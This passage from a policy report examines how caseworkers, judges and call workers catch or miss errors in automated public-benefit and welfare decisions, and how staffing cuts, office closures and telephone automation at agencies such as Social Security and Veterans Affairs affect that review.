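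The data protection authority banned the system in August 2020, a few months before its planned national launch, so there are no years of override records like Poland's. Such records would have been hard to interpret anyway, because an adviser who disagreed with a prediction would have waited up to two years for the outcome, and by then the help the jobseeker had or hadn't received would have affected it.

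### Wrong scores in Allegheny County

Some staff are much better at resisting bad scores. In Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, call workers at a child welfare hotline decide which reports of possible neglect or abuse to investigate. In August 2016 the county gave them a tool that uses public records to score each report from 1 to 20, based on the risk that a child will be removed from home or that someone will report the family again. If the predicted removal risk reaches 18, the tool labels the investigation mandatory, and a call worker needs a supervisor's approval to drop the case.

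After the launch, a technical fault fed wrong values into the tool, often zeros where the records contained something else. Call workers therefore saw some scores that were too high or too low. The county disclosed the fault, and *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop* (De-Arteaga, Fogliato and Chouldechova, 2020) recalculated what the scores should have been for about 11,800 reports. Planting such errors in real reports of child abuse would be unethical, so the fault offered a rare chance to see how experienced staff respond to wrong scores.

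Call workers investigated 66 percent of all cases that the tool labelled mandatory, but only 57 percent of those labelled mandatory by mistake. They did better with scores that were too low. Among reports with a displayed score between 11 and 15, they investigated almost 60 percent of those that should have scored higher, compared with around 30 percent of the others. Social workers who then visited the families accepted more than half of the underscored cases for services, but only 15 percent of the rest. The call workers had evidently noticed real problems that the score missed.

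Caseworkers took some account of the tool's recommendations. Before the tool was introduced, they investigated 58 percent of the cases that would have qualified for the mandatory label, and afterwards they investigated 71 percent. The overall investigation rate stayed at about 45 percent, so the tool changed which families they investigated more than how many.

The study is less encouraging about false alarms. More than half of the families mistakenly given a mandatory label were still investigated, and below the highest scores, call workers showed no clear tendency to discount scores that were too high. For benefit claimants, an inflated score is often the more dangerous error because it leads to a demand for documents or a suspended payment. The study is also a limited test of human judgement, because most of the scoring errors were small and the recalculated score is still only the model's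 estimate of risk.

De-Arteaga and colleagues think the working arrangements helped. Call workers had information from the call and could open the original records, which still contained the right values. They had also done the job without a score. The scores came without explanations, which may have encouraged workers to keep reading the records, although an explanation might also have exposed the fault. It is unclear whether people hired after the tool arrived would do as well, which matters for any benefit agency whose experienced staff are leaving.

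Cheng and colleagues (2022), in *How Child Welfare Workers Reduce Racial Disparities in Algorithmic Decisions*, analysed four years of the county's screening decisions and interviewed call workers. The gap between the investigation rates of Black and white children was 9 percent with the workers' decisions, and would have been 20 percent if the county had followed the algorithm alone. The workers said they considered the family's whole situation and made allowances for the algorithm's limitations.

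De-Arteaga and colleagues found that the tool neither significantly reduced nor increased racial disparities. This is compatible with the narrower gap that Cheng and colleagues found, because De-Arteaga and colleagues compared decisions before and after the county introduced the tool, while Cheng and colleagues compared workers' decisions with what the tool would have decided alone. A narrower gap also doesn't prove that individual decisions were more accurate, and Cheng and colleagues' results on accuracy were less clear.

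### What experiments add

In field studies, it is often unclear whether a recommendation was right. Experimenters can settle that in advance, though usually with less realistic decisions.

Alon-Barkat and Busuioc (2023) ran three experiments in the Netherlands for *Human–AI Interactions in Public Sector Decision Making*. In the first, 605 people judged teachers using a prediction that conflicted with other evidence. The researchers told some of them that an algorithm had made the prediction and others that a human expert had. People followed the algorithm no more readily than the expert, so the researchers found no evidence of automation bias. Participants gave advice no extra weight because it came from a computer, but they could still have trusted bad advice from both sources too much.

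The second experiment, with 904 people, produced the same result and also tested selective adherence, the tendency to follow advice more readily when it fits a stereotype. Participants were more inclined to accept a prediction of poor performance if the teacher belonged to a negatively stereotyped ethnic minority. Whether the advice came from an algorithm or an expert again made no significant difference. In a benefit office, caseworkers with this tendency would catch fewer false flags on minority claimants than on others. The office's average catch rate could look acceptable even if caseworkers missed most of the false flags on one group.

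The 1,345 civil servants in the third experiment showed neither bias. The researchers ran it shortly after the Dutch childcare benefits scandal, when discrimination by algorithm had been front-page news, and they suspect that the scandal had made civil servants more alert. If so, the effect may fade, and the result may not mean that professionals are generally fairer than the public.

In an experiment by the European Commission's Joint Research Centre (Gaudeul and colleagues), hiring and lending professionals in Italy and Germany followed unfair recommendations as readily as fair ones. Fair recommendations led to choices with less gender bias, but participants' own prejudices still affected the results. In interviews, participants said they needed guidance on when to override recommendations. For an agency, the lesson is to remove bias from the tool before use, because an ordinary reviewer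 may not notice it.

People can also be too sceptical of advice. In an experiment with members of the public and cadets at the US Military Academy at West Point, *What is Human in Judgment* (2026) found that the public followed wrong advice in 9.0 percent of trials and the cadets in 3.9 percent. Both groups rejected right advice more often than they followed wrong advice. These are shares of all trials, so the comparison depends partly on how often the advice was right, because people who mostly receive good advice have more chances to reject it. Similarly, caseworkers in the example with 10,000 recommendations had 9,500 chances to reject a correct recommendation and only 500 to correct a wrong one.

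### Judges who override

Angelova, Dobbie and Yang (2025), in *Algorithmic Recommendations and Human Discretion*, measured whether American bail judges improve decisions when they override an algorithm's recommendations. The judges decide whether to release defendants before trial, and the algorithm's recommendations are based on predicted misconduct. If a judge detains someone, nobody can observe how that person would have behaved after release. The researchers therefore compared judges who released different shares of similar defendants, which was possible because cases were assigned to judges almost at random.

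Ninety percent of the judges did worse than the algorithm would have done when they overrode it. Most judges' overrides were no better than random. The other 10 percent beat the algorithm on both accuracy and fairness. The researchers found some evidence that these judges made more use of relevant information the algorithm lacked and were less likely to overreact to a striking event.

Bail judges are experienced professionals with ample authority to disagree, so the study seriously challenges the idea that more discretion means better decisions. It is consistent with Green's (2022) argument in *The flaws of policies requiring human oversight of government algorithms* that governments shouldn't treat human oversight as a sufficient safeguard. Not all of the study applies to benefits, however, because a judge has to predict what a defendant will do, while Ruth has to establish whether Social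 Security pays Denise $900 every month, which she can look up today.

The distinction may also affect which mistakes caseworkers make. De-Arteaga and colleagues note that most research on automation bias involves diagnosis, where there is a fact to discover, while most research on reluctance to use algorithms involves prediction. This suggests that an agency should worry most about missed errors when software reads pay slips, and also watch for mistaken overrides when it predicts fraud or job prospects. This is tentative because the call workers in Allegheny County were dealing with predictions and often disagreed with them for good reason.

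The problem of missing outcomes applies more directly. An auditor may tell Ruth if she wrongly approves a claim, but she may never hear about a wrongful refusal if the claimant gives up. Over years of experience, she could then become stricter without becoming more accurate. An agency could correct for this by rechecking some refusals and showing caseworkers the results.

The large difference between judges also matters. If one caseworker in an office makes excellent overrides and nine make poor ones, the office might look at the average, discourage all overrides, and lose the judgement of its best reviewer. It would do better to find out what she checks and teach the others to check the same things.

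### Caseworkers and language models

Researchers studying language models in casework have paid more attention to what the tools can do than to how staff respond to them. The Canadian child welfare study by Moon and colleagues, for instance, didn't test whether the software helped caseworkers make better decisions. It reviews earlier work in which homelessness caseworkers took part in design sessions and showed interest in tools that would help them use information from long case notes. Caseworkers often struggle to find the main problem in a thick file, so their interest is understandable, but it doesn't show how often they would notice a bad summary.

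The same review describes research on older predictive tools in child welfare, in which caseworkers knew the tools' faults and overrode wrong outputs or changed the inputs, much as in Poland. Staff may find this harder with a language model, because a risk score is one number to accept or reject, while a summary contains many statements and may leave something out. If the summary of Denise's file doesn't mention that the $900 was back pay, Ruth has no recommendation to override and can't tell from the summary that a fact is missing.

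Researchers use the term "omission error" for failing to act because the software didn't give an alert, and "commission error" for acting on a wrong recommendation. An override log might reveal commission errors, but not omission errors. To measure omission errors, an agency would have to give some caseworkers a summary of the case file and others the full file, then compare their decisions on the same claims. Testing only the summary's accuracy wouldn't be enough, because a caseworker might notice that a fact is missing or misread a good summary.

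### Why some staff catch more errors than others

Local knowledge explains part of this. Call workers in Allegheny County had information the model didn't have, including what the caller had just told them. The better bail judges also seem to have used information the algorithm lacked. Participants in many experiments see only what the researchers show them, so those experiments may underestimate what a good caseworker can add, and may overestimate it in offices where caseworkers never speak to claimants.

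Errors also differ in how visible they are. Anyone who opens the records can easily spot a zero where there should be a long history. A discriminatory pattern is much harder to see from individual files. If software wrongly flags 20 percent of foreign claimants and 10 percent of others, each flag may look plausible, and a caseworker who handles 30 files a day can't reliably notice the difference, so someone has to compare the totals for each group. This may be why call workers could correct faulty scores while the hiring and lending professionals didn't resist unfair recommendations.

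*Computer Says No* (2021), a review of research on decision support, reports that feeling accountable makes people less prone to automation bias, as it did in the simulated flight tasks. In the Polish job centres, accountability made caseworkers more prone to it, because they feared having to answer for their overrides.

The same tension can exist in an office with better results. Kawakami and colleagues (2022) interviewed and observed call workers for *Improving Human-AI Partnerships in Child Welfare*, and found that organisational pressures and knowledge of the family both affected how much workers relied on the tool. Good reviewers may therefore stop disagreeing with the tool when they think they have done so too often.

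*Budgeting Discretion* (Pokharel, Das and Fowler, 2026) presents a mathematical model in which a caseworker can make only a limited number of overrides in a given period, because of managers' scrutiny or a shortage of places in a programme. She should use an override only if its benefit is greater than the expected value of saving it. Suppose she has two cases left and one override. Overriding the second recommendation is equally likely to do 10 units of good or none, so saving the override is worth 5 units on average. She should use it on the first case only if it would do more than 5 units of good. If it would do 4, it is rational for her to let the recommendation stand, even though overriding it would improve that decision.

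The researchers compared the model with records from homelessness services in St. Louis, where caseworkers assign households to emergency shelters or to scarcer transitional housing. Caseworkers departed from the usual rule more often when people had recently left a programme and freed up places, and less often when programmes were congested. They also departed from it more often on Mondays and early in the financial year. The researchers had to infer the usual rule from past assignments, and they note that staffing and intake schedules could explain the calendar pattern. Even so, an agency could see its override rate fall because places had run out and mistakenly conclude that its software had improved.

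Benefits caseworkers are often short of time, and new software can make this worse. AUTO-WELF (2025) reports that caseworkers must regularly change how they work to fit new systems while their organisations' demands also shift.

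## How staffing cuts weaken human review

An agency largely fixes the time available for each review when it decides how many caseworkers to employ and how many claims its software will flag. If *R* reviewers each have *T* minutes a day for flagged claims, and the software flags *F* claims a day, the average time per flag is

$$\frac{R \times T}{F}$$

If 100 reviewers with 360 minutes each share 1,800 flagged claims, each claim gets 20 minutes. If the agency then loses 12 percent of its reviewers and the number of flagged claims rises by half, each claim gets less than 12 minutes. The extra claims account for more of this drop than the lost staff. An agency can therefore weaken its reviews without dismissing anyone, by lowering the score at which the software flags a claim.

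The average understates the change because every file takes some minimum time. Suppose a caseworker like Ruth needs five minutes to open a file and read the flag, and another 20 if she checks it properly, which includes calling the claimant.

| | Reviewers | Flags a day | Minutes per flag | Share of flags staff can check properly |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| At the start | 100 | 1,800 | 20.0 | 75% |
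| Fewer staff | 88 | 1,800 | 17.6 | 63% |
| More flags | 100 | 2,700 | 13.3 | 42% |
| Both | 88 | 2,700 | 11.7 | 34% |

The time per flag falls by 41 percent between the first row and the last, but the share of flags that staff can check properly falls by more than half.

If the agency kept reviews at 20 minutes each, its 88 reviewers would finish 1,584 of each day's 2,700 flags and leave 1,116 for later. After ten working days, more than 11,000 claims would be waiting, some perhaps with payments on hold. To avoid this backlog without rushing reviews, the agency would need 150 reviewers or a much higher threshold for flagging.

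### Why a backlog favours the quickest answer

Targets for finished files already discourage Ruth from calling claimants. A backlog gives her a more defensible reason to stop, because each call delays the other claimants in the queue, and a longer queue means that more people are delayed.

A backlog pushes staff towards whichever answer closes the file soonest. That is often agreement with the software, but if a claimant hasn't replied to a letter, it may be a refusal for lack of documents.

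The formula also does not account for reviewers' experience. When staff can properly check only a third of the flags, it matters a lot which third they choose, and people who have handled thousands of claims will probably choose better. The call workers in Allegheny County who noticed faulty scores had done the job before the scores existed. Agencies that shrink through early retirement lose long-serving employees in particular, and the remaining staff have to train any replacements.

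### Indiana removes the local caseworker

Indiana provides the best causal evidence of the effects of taking local caseworkers out of the process. In 2006 Governor Mitch Daniels called the state's welfare system "plagued by high error rates, fraud, wasted dollars" and poor service. According to Wu and Meyer (2023), in *Certification and Recertification in Welfare Programs*, officials expected online and telephone applications to be quicker and thought that personal relationships between caseworkers and clients invited fraud. One caseworker had colluded with members of a church to take $62,000 in benefits, but the state's SNAP error rates were only slightly above the national average and lower than those of Ohio and Michigan.

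The plan had outside supporters. The Heritage Foundation's *Congress Should Not Block Welfare Modernization in Indiana* called the old paper-based system a broken bureaucracy and blamed unions for a bill in Congress that would have stopped states from contracting out food stamp work.

Indiana signed a ten-year, $1.3 billion contract with IBM and transferred about 1,500 of the welfare agency's 2,200 employees to the company's call centres. On paper, state officials still made the final decision on eligibility in every case.

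Caseworkers used to have their own list of families, whom they met in person and guided through the whole application. The new system put tasks in a computerised queue, and applicants spoke to a different operator every time they called. In December 2007, about 11,000 documents were waiting to be processed, and by early 2009 nearly 283,000 documents had been lost. Staff often treated a mistake on a form as a refusal to cooperate, and the notices that followed didn't say what the mistake was. According to research by the political scientist Virginia Eubanks that Wu and Meyer cite, some call-centre workers had fallen so far behind that they recommended refusals early to make their work look punctual. A woman with terminal cancer lost her benefits after missing her renewal interview because she was in hospital, even though she called to explain.

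These accounts, drawn from interviews and court papers, show how claims went wrong but not how many did. Indiana's staged rollout makes it possible to estimate the number. IBM took over 12 counties in October 2007, 27 more in March 2008 and another 20 that May. The state halted the expansion in January 2009 because the system was performing badly, which left 33 of its 92 counties on the old system.

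Wu and Meyer used records on nearly three million recipients to compare enrolment in the converted counties with enrolment in the others, before and after the change. In this difference-in-differences design, any gap that opens after the conversion is the effect of the new system, provided the two groups would otherwise have moved in parallel. That assumption looks reasonable because SNAP enrolment in the two groups had moved together for 18 years, through booms and recessions, and no similar gap appeared in Social Security or Medicare, which IBM didn't handle. Wu and Meyer left out the two most populous counties, which differ too much from the rest.

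They measured the effect on SNAP, Medicaid and Temporary Assistance for Needy Families (TANF), which pays cash to poor families with children.

| Programme | How often recipients renew | Fall in enrolment after one year | Gap four years after the system ended |
|---|---|---|---|
| TANF | Every 6 months | 24% | None |
| SNAP | Every 6 to 12 months | 15% | 3%, not statistically significant |
| Medicaid | Every 12 months | 4% | 2% |

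The programmes that required the most frequent renewals lost the most people. Wu and Meyer checked whether this was because TANF families are needier and cope less well with paperwork. Among people who had been receiving all three benefits before the change, the differences were much the same, so the demands of renewal seem to explain most of the pattern.

Renewal also did the most harm to people who needed help. People who left SNAP in the converted counties had earlier incomes 7.9 percent lower than those who left elsewhere, and were more likely to have a disability. Among new applicants, by contrast, better-off people were more likely to give up or fail. Poorer counties lost a larger share of their recipients than richer ones.

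Indiana may have achieved some of its aims. After 2008, the share of SNAP cases with overpayments fell sharply in the state compared with the country as a whole, so some of the people who lost benefits were probably not entitled to them. But that comparison covers the whole state and can't separate the converted counties from the others.

The study measures the effect of the whole package, including call centres, document scanning, harsher treatment of mistakes and the loss of a familiar caseworker. It doesn't isolate the effect of staff numbers, and many of the former state employees continued doing welfare work, but for IBM. It is therefore strong evidence about losing a caseworker who knows the case, but weaker evidence about a 12 percent staff cut in an otherwise unchanged office. Indiana ended the contract in December 2009 and moved eligibility work back to local offices, where claimants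 had more chance to meet a caseworker.

### Social Security since 2025

Researchers cannot measure the effect of recent federal cuts in the United States in the same way, because the cuts were not staggered. The Social Security Administration has eliminated more than 7,100 posts, over 13 percent of its staff, in what IBTimes UK's *Applying for Disability Benefits?* describes as the largest reduction in its history. Researchers who interviewed organisations that help disability claimants heard about missing paperwork, long delays and the loss of experienced employees who used to sort out complicated cases. A paralegal in Kansas City said many cases were "stuck in purgatory because they don't have enough workers to work them".

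The agency disputes that service has worsened. It says waits at field offices have fallen by 30 percent and delays for disability hearings by 40 percent. Its published counts also show that pending first-time disability claims fell from more than 1.2 million in mid-2024 to under a million a year later.

Both accounts could be accurate, because federal staff take the application and check the non-medical rules, while state agencies judge most of the medical evidence. Cuts to federal staff could make it harder to submit a complete claim even as the medical queue gets shorter. Applications also fell by 7 percent in the first half of 2025 compared with a year earlier, which would shorten the queue even if no one worked faster.

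The testimony has a different weakness, which is that people who represent claimants mostly see the claims that run into trouble. Their accounts show what can go wrong but are a poor guide to how often it does. Neither they nor the agency measured whether staff now examine files more or less carefully. A better test would compare how often appeals overturn refusals issued before and after the cuts, but many of those appeals will take years.

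### The dispute over veterans' claims

The Department of Veterans Affairs (VA) compensates veterans for disabilities that stem from their service. At a House hearing in July 2026, Robert Orifici, VA's acting deputy chief information officer, said that every disability claim is "decided by a trained VA employee". Nikki Budzinski, the subcommittee's senior Democrat, replied that staff cuts since January 2025 had made it harder to keep a person involved. FedScoop's *VA's AI use to fix disability claims backlog sparks concerns from Congress* gives a figure of 2,700 claims examiners, which seems to be the number lost. VA says it now has more than 13,000 people processing claims, so a loss of that size would be about a sixth of the earlier total if both figures count the same jobs.

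Budzinski also said that the VA punished employees for missing production standards while giving them unreliable tools, and that examiners felt more like an "unpaid software tester".

If the cuts were that large, they did not increase the backlog, which VA defines as claims pending for more than 125 days. The backlog was below 90,000 in March 2026, 66 percent lower than in January 2025, according to GovCIO Media & Research's *VA Uses Automation, AI to Process Record Benefits Claims*. It fell further by July, even though veterans submitted a record 3.15 million claims in fiscal year 2026, according to Keller's *The VA plans to hire more than 2,000 more claims processors*. The dispute is about whether the faster processing caused mistakes. Katz (2026), in *The VA's Race to Shrink Its Backlog Is Leading to 'Egregious' Mistakes*, described wrong decisions and long appeals that had left veterans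 without benefits.

Much of the argument concerns Automated Decision Support, a tool VA introduced in December 2021. It collects a veteran's records, searches them for keywords and writes a summary for the employee who will rate the claim. Before that, it determines whether the file is ready for rating or the veteran needs another medical examination. Raters who are short of time have little chance to check the summary against the records. In a 2025 case, an appeals judge found "significant discrepancies" between an automated summary and the veteran's treatment records. VA had denied that veteran's asthma claim without an asthma examination.

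Reporters at Arizona State University's Howard Center for Investigative Journalism compared the tool's expansion with VA's appeal statistics. They reported in KSL's *As Veterans Affairs expands automation, it commits more errors on veterans' claims* that errors in gathering evidence had risen from about 66,000 in fiscal year 2021 to more than 329,000 in 2026. VA said there was no evidence that the tool caused errors, and that reviewers were finding more errors because the number of refusals going to higher-level review, a second look inside the department, had quadrupled since 2020.

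That could account for most of the increase in the count, but it doesn't explain why the share of decisions that reviewers sent back rose from 23 percent in 2021 to 35 percent in 2026. Decisions may have gotten worse, or the veterans who now ask for a review may have stronger cases. VA's statistics don't separate the software's errors from those of staff, and the rise began more than three years before the 2025 cuts. The figures therefore show that errors and automation grew together, but they provide very little evidence about staffing.

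VA's own measure put accuracy at nearly 94 percent in 2026, but it covers a sample of both approvals and refusals. The error rate could be much higher than 6 percent among the refusals that veterans challenge.

Orifici's assurance was about disability claims, but VA also pays compensation to the surviving family of a veteran who died from a service-related condition. VA's software can grant these claims, from the first step to the letter, without anyone opening the file. Claims that it can't grant go to staff. VA's inspector general examined a sample of 160 grants in *Review of Automated Decisions for Veterans' Service-Connected Death Claims* (2026) and estimated that at least 8,000 out of about 8,100 had a legal or procedural defect in the decision or the letter.

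The defects were less serious than that number suggests. The evidence supported most of the grants, and the inspectors estimated that at least 2 percent had wrong payments, worth at least $2.7 million. Most decisions listed only the death certificate as evidence. Many letters left out findings in the claimant's favour, such as that the veteran's death was connected to military service. Those findings generally bind later decision-makers, so a widow in a dispute with VA years later may need a letter that states them.

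VA staff checked these automated decisions, but their checklist mainly covered whether the software had extracted the data correctly and followed its rules, not everything the law requires in a decision. An analyst had reported the incomplete lists of evidence in April 2020, and the department closed the report the same month without fixing the problem. VA maintains that the decisions comply with the law, though it agreed to revise the checklist. The decisions date from September 2023 to August 2024, so the 2025 cuts didn't cause these errors. But an agency that hopes to manage with fewer reviewers will depend more heavily on the few people who check the system as a whole.

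Claims staff made serious mistakes too. In a separate report, the inspector general estimated that VA claims processors mishandled about 34 percent (9,300 of 27,100) of the 2024 cases that involved cutting a veteran's disability pay, according to MyMilitaryBenefits' *VA Inspector General*. Some families never got the advance notice that federal law requires. VA OIG (2026) found that the department was still closing some of these cases too early in 2025. Keeping all the 2024 staff would not have lowered the error rate.

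### Arizona's layoffs and a remark about IT

Arizona's Department of Economic Security, which runs SNAP in the state, laid off about 5 percent of its employees in July 2025. Congress had just extended SNAP's work rules to more people and approved the charges for high error rates. SNAP enrolment in Arizona then fell steeply.

The layoffs could have reduced enrolment, since a shortage of caseworkers would certainly lead to missed interviews and unread documents. But the new work rules would have reduced it even in a fully staffed office, and the threat of federal charges gives any state a reason to ask applicants for more proof. These changes affected the whole state at around the same time, so Arizona has no comparison group like Indiana's unconverted counties. Knowing the reason for each refusal would help a little in separating the causes. The layoffs probably mattered less if most people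 lost benefits because they didn't meet the work rules, while staffing is a likelier cause if most lost them over missed interviews.

In October 2026 Rudolf Rojas, an IT programme manager and security lead at the US Department of Agriculture, which oversees SNAP, said that keeping a human in the loop was "untenable" in IT work, including work with AI agents on the department's computer networks, because "we just don't have the resources anymore". *Keeping a human in the AI loop is 'untenable' due to cuts* (Will, 2026) reports that he wanted the agents to have minimal privileges, and would let them run without a person only if the agency had analysed its networks and had a very good system for managing risk. He wasn't talking about SNAP eligibility decisions, which belong to state merit staff, so his remark is evidence only that one federal IT manager sees staff cuts as a reason to give up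 human oversight.

### Whether automation frees staff for harder cases

Many officials and vendors expect software to let caseworkers spend less time typing and more time on people with complicated circumstances. Federal News Network's commentary *Why investing in social services technology means investing in caseworkers* (2026), which lists the data company Equifax among its topics, presents reliable automation as an investment in the staff who run benefits.

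MeriTalk's *VA Plans New AI Tools to Cut Administrative Burden* reports that VA employees who used general-purpose AI tools saved about six hours a week, according to Kimberly McManus, the department's acting chief AI officer. She also said that 80 percent of users reported being happier in their jobs and better able to devote time to veterans. Both figures come from the department's own study and aren't specific to claims staff.

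Suppose the 88 remaining reviewers in the earlier example each saved six hours a week and spent them all on flagged claims. Each would have 432 minutes a day for those claims instead of 360, which would more than make up for the 12 lost colleagues. But with 2,700 flags a day, each flag would still get only 14 minutes. Time savings of this size can offset a moderate staff cut, but not one combined with a large increase in flags.

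Managers also have to let caseworkers keep the time that software saves. VA's IT office requested funding for 931 fewer posts in fiscal year 2026 and gave "a shift towards automation and digital services" as one reason, according to FedScoop's *VA acting CIO defends IT workforce reorg amid lawmaker pushback*. Those are IT jobs, but a benefit agency's finance department can cut caseworker posts for the same reason. If it cuts them before the software has saved any time, the remaining caseworkers gain no extra time, and they fall behind if the software saves less than expected.

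Faster decisions are a poor measure of staff time saved. In MeriTalk's *VA's OIT Staff Saving 8 Hours a Week With AI, Official Says*, a VA official said that AI and automation had cut the time to process pension claims from about 160 days to under 60. But claims spend much of their processing time waiting, and she recalled that they used to sit in boxes for months as they moved between offices. Eliminating that wait helps claimants, but it doesn't give caseworkers more time for difficult files.

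Trelleborg, in southern Sweden, is probably the best-known example of automation that did free staff. Around 2017 the municipality began using software for routine social assistance decisions and shifted caseworkers towards helping people find jobs. In its own before-and-after account, it reported much quicker decisions, fewer people on assistance, and far fewer employees handling applications. But jobs were fairly plentiful in Sweden then, and Trelleborg had also put more emphasis on job-seeking, so the fall in recipients doesn't show how much difference the software made. The account also doesn't show whether people with complicated problems got more attention than before.

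Kungsbacka, near Gothenburg, tried to copy the Trelleborg model, which was supposed to give experienced staff more time for clients. Instead, 12 of its 16 caseworkers resigned in protest, and the office lost most of its experienced staff. Two municipalities are too few to show which outcome is more common, but their experiences suggest that the software's effect depends partly on whether caseworkers believe they will still be able to use their judgement, which the agency says it wants to free up.

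### Adding people instead

Services Australia, which pays most of the country's benefits, had a large queue of unprocessed claims in late 2023, and the government funded 3,000 more staff. The number of outstanding claims fell by hundreds of thousands in the first half of 2024. Some of that fall may have been seasonal, because many students claim around the start of the Australian academic year, and no part of the country went without the extra staff for comparison. Still, the extra staff probably helped considerably. A shorter queue removes one of the pressures that make it hard for caseworkers to find time to phone claimants, though it doesn't prove that decisions improved.

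In October 2026, VA also announced plans to hire more than 2,000 new claims staff for fiscal year 2027, an increase of around 15 percent, but it set no target for waiting times. In the capacity formula, 15 percent more reviewers means 15 percent more time per claim if the workload stays the same. VA's workload has grown by 80 percent in four years, however, and experienced examiners will have to spend time training the recruits during their first months.

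## Keeping offices, telephones and staff within reach

Hiring more staff helps claimants only if they can reach them. Agencies are moving much of their contact with the public to websites and automated telephone lines. This suits many people, but some of those who most need a caseworker stop claiming benefits. Two American studies measured how claims change when caseworkers become harder or easier to reach.

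### What happens when an office closes

The economists Albert Nichols and Richard Zeckhauser gave a respectable argument in 1982 for making benefits slightly awkward to claim. They said the hassle puts off people whose time is worth more elsewhere, so the money goes to those who need it most. The argument works less well if the hassle takes mental effort as well as time. A form that takes a graduate 20 minutes may be too difficult for someone with a brain injury to complete.

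Deshpande and Li (2019), in *Who Is Screened Out?*, tested the argument using the closures of 118 Social Security field offices from 2000 onwards. These offices help people apply for disability benefits but don't judge the medical evidence, so a closure makes applying harder without changing who decides the claim.

For each closure, the researchers compared zip codes that had just lost their nearest office with zip codes that would lose theirs more than two years later. Areas that kept their offices would have been a worse comparison, because Social Security tended to close offices in smaller places that had other offices nearby. The timing of the closures looks random, and applications in the two groups had followed parallel trends before the closures.

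After an office closed, disability applications from the area fell by 10 percent, and the number of people awarded benefits fell by 16 percent. The drop lasted for at least two years. An applicant's chance of success fell by about 7 percent (0.84 ÷ 0.90 ≈ 0.93), whereas it would have risen if the extra hassle had mainly put off people with weak claims. The people most likely to drop out had moderately severe conditions, little education and low earnings. Some of the fall in awards may have been among people who still applied but had less help collecting their medical records.

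Deshpande and Li attribute 54 percent of the fall in applications after office closures to crowding at neighbouring offices, 42 percent to other difficulties of switching offices and only 4 percent to longer drives. At the neighbouring offices, the number of applications that took more than 40 days to process rose by 70 percent. Staff from a closed office could usually move to another one in the region, so the agency's savings were mostly on rent.

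Whether the closures were worth it depends on who should get disability benefits. Deshpande and Li estimate that, under the government's medical standard, the closures cost society 5.4 times as much as they saved. If only people with the most severe conditions deserve help, the closures saved slightly more than they cost, because those people mostly kept applying. Results also vary by programme. The same paper cites an experiment in which help with SNAP applications mainly brought in people who were healthier and entitled to smaller payments, which fits Nichols and Zeckhauser better.

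Online applications for SSI began only in 2017, after the period Deshpande and Li studied, so closing an office today might deter fewer people. But the applicants who dropped out had little education and low earnings, and they are probably among the least likely to apply online.

### Letting applicants choose when to talk

A claimant can miss the caseworker even when the office is open and its telephones work. SNAP applicants must complete an interview within 30 days. Los Angeles County scheduled the interview without asking the applicant, sent the time by post, and had a caseworker call up to three times. NBER's *SNAP Eligibility Enforcement and Program Adoption* reports that a third of the online applications it examined from 2018–19 failed because of a missed interview, about five times as many as failed because the applicant was ineligible. Another 8.3 percent failed for missing proof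 of income. People with jobs missed more interviews than people without, as one would expect when someone like Denise can't answer the telephone while bathing a client.

The county then tried letting applicants phone in for their interviews. *Administrative Burden and Procedural Denials* (Giannella, Homonoff and colleagues, 2023) reports an experiment with 65,000 people who had applied through GetCalFresh, a website run by Code for America. Everyone got a scheduled interview in the usual way. A randomly chosen group also got messages saying they could call a special line and do the interview whenever it suited them.

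| | Difference the call-in line made |
|---|---|
| Approved within 30 days | Up 6.2 percentage points |
| Approved within five days | Up from 14 to 28 percent |
| On SNAP at any time in the next five months | Up 2.2 percentage points |

The effect shrank over time because some people in the other group reapplied or sorted out their applications late, but they went without food assistance in the meantime. Only half of those offered the line called it, so if the messages alone had no effect, the line raised a caller's chance of approval within 30 days by about 12 percentage points.

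Letting people call at any time didn't seem to jam the line. It helped people just as much when applications surged unexpectedly at the end of 2020, and applicants who weren't offered the line did no worse after it opened at their office. However, the county had hired extra caseworkers during the pandemic, and an agency with a shrinking staff might not get the same result. Everyone in the experiment had also applied online, so it doesn't show how to reach people who can't.

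The county didn't relax any eligibility check. Callers went through the same interview with a caseworker from the same pool, and Giannella and colleagues estimate that all the extra approvals went to eligible people.

### Social Security's telephone agent

The Social Security Administration's national telephone line received about 94 million calls in fiscal year 2025. Callers first reach an automated system with a chatbot that answers 74 common questions. They can complete some tasks, such as requesting a replacement Medicare card, without speaking to anyone. Automation handled around 300,000 calls a month in 2024 and almost 2.9 million a month in 2025, according to the SSA Office of the Inspector General's *Social Security Administration’s Telephone Metrics* (2025). By 2026 it was handling 40 percent of calls, and people who called a local field office also had an automated option.

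The agency says its service has never been better. Newsroom America's *Social Security Administration Claims Best Performance in Agency History for FY 2026* (2026) reports the agency's figure of 5.6 minutes for the average speed of answer in fiscal year 2026, compared with 28 minutes in 2024. Both figures are averages for a whole year, so comparing them is reasonable on this measure.

Some of the agency's other comparisons make its improvement look larger. In May 2026 the Social Security Administration (2026) compared 6.6 minutes with 42 minutes in 2024, but the 42 minutes came from November 2023, the worst month of that fiscal year. By September 2024 the figure had fallen to 12 minutes. In an August release, the Social Security Administration (2026) compared 0.6 minutes for the single month of July 2026 with 34 minutes for 2024, although nine months earlier the Social Security Administration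 (2025) had given the 2024 average as 28 minutes.

### What the average leaves out

The average speed of answer covers only calls that an employee eventually answered. If the expected wait is more than five minutes, the system offers a callback, and anyone who accepts the first offer counts as having waited zero minutes.

| What happened | Calls | Effect on the published average |
|---|---|---|
| Automation handled the call | 35 million | None |
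| An employee called back | 23.8 million | Usually counts as a zero-minute wait |
| The caller stayed on the line until an employee answered | 9.3 million | Counts in full |
| The caller gave up, missed the callback, never got one, or heard a busy message | About 25 million | None |

The published average for the year was 15 minutes. People who accepted a callback waited another 108.6 minutes on average, and they made up 72 percent of the callers who reached an employee. The average time before a caller spoke to someone was therefore roughly

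$$15 + 0.72 \times 108.6 \approx 93 \text{ minutes}$$

Waiting for a callback is less unpleasant than waiting on hold. Callers can do other things in the meantime, such as cook dinner, and those who pay by the minute save money. But a callback doesn't shorten the wait, and an hour and a half may be too long for a claimant who needs an answer before her shift starts.

Waits fell during 2025 even by this stricter measure, from about two and a quarter hours in January to about three quarters of an hour in September. The inspector general concluded that the published figures were accurate and that service had improved, and the Social Security Administration (2025) emphasised both findings in its response. Nextgov/FCW's *SSA phone wait times longer than publicly reported metrics, per OIG report* (2025) reported that the commissioner, Frank Bisignano, had used "wait time" and "average speed of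 answer" interchangeably. In June 2025 the published figure was 13.3 minutes, while callers who stayed on hold waited 64.5 minutes.

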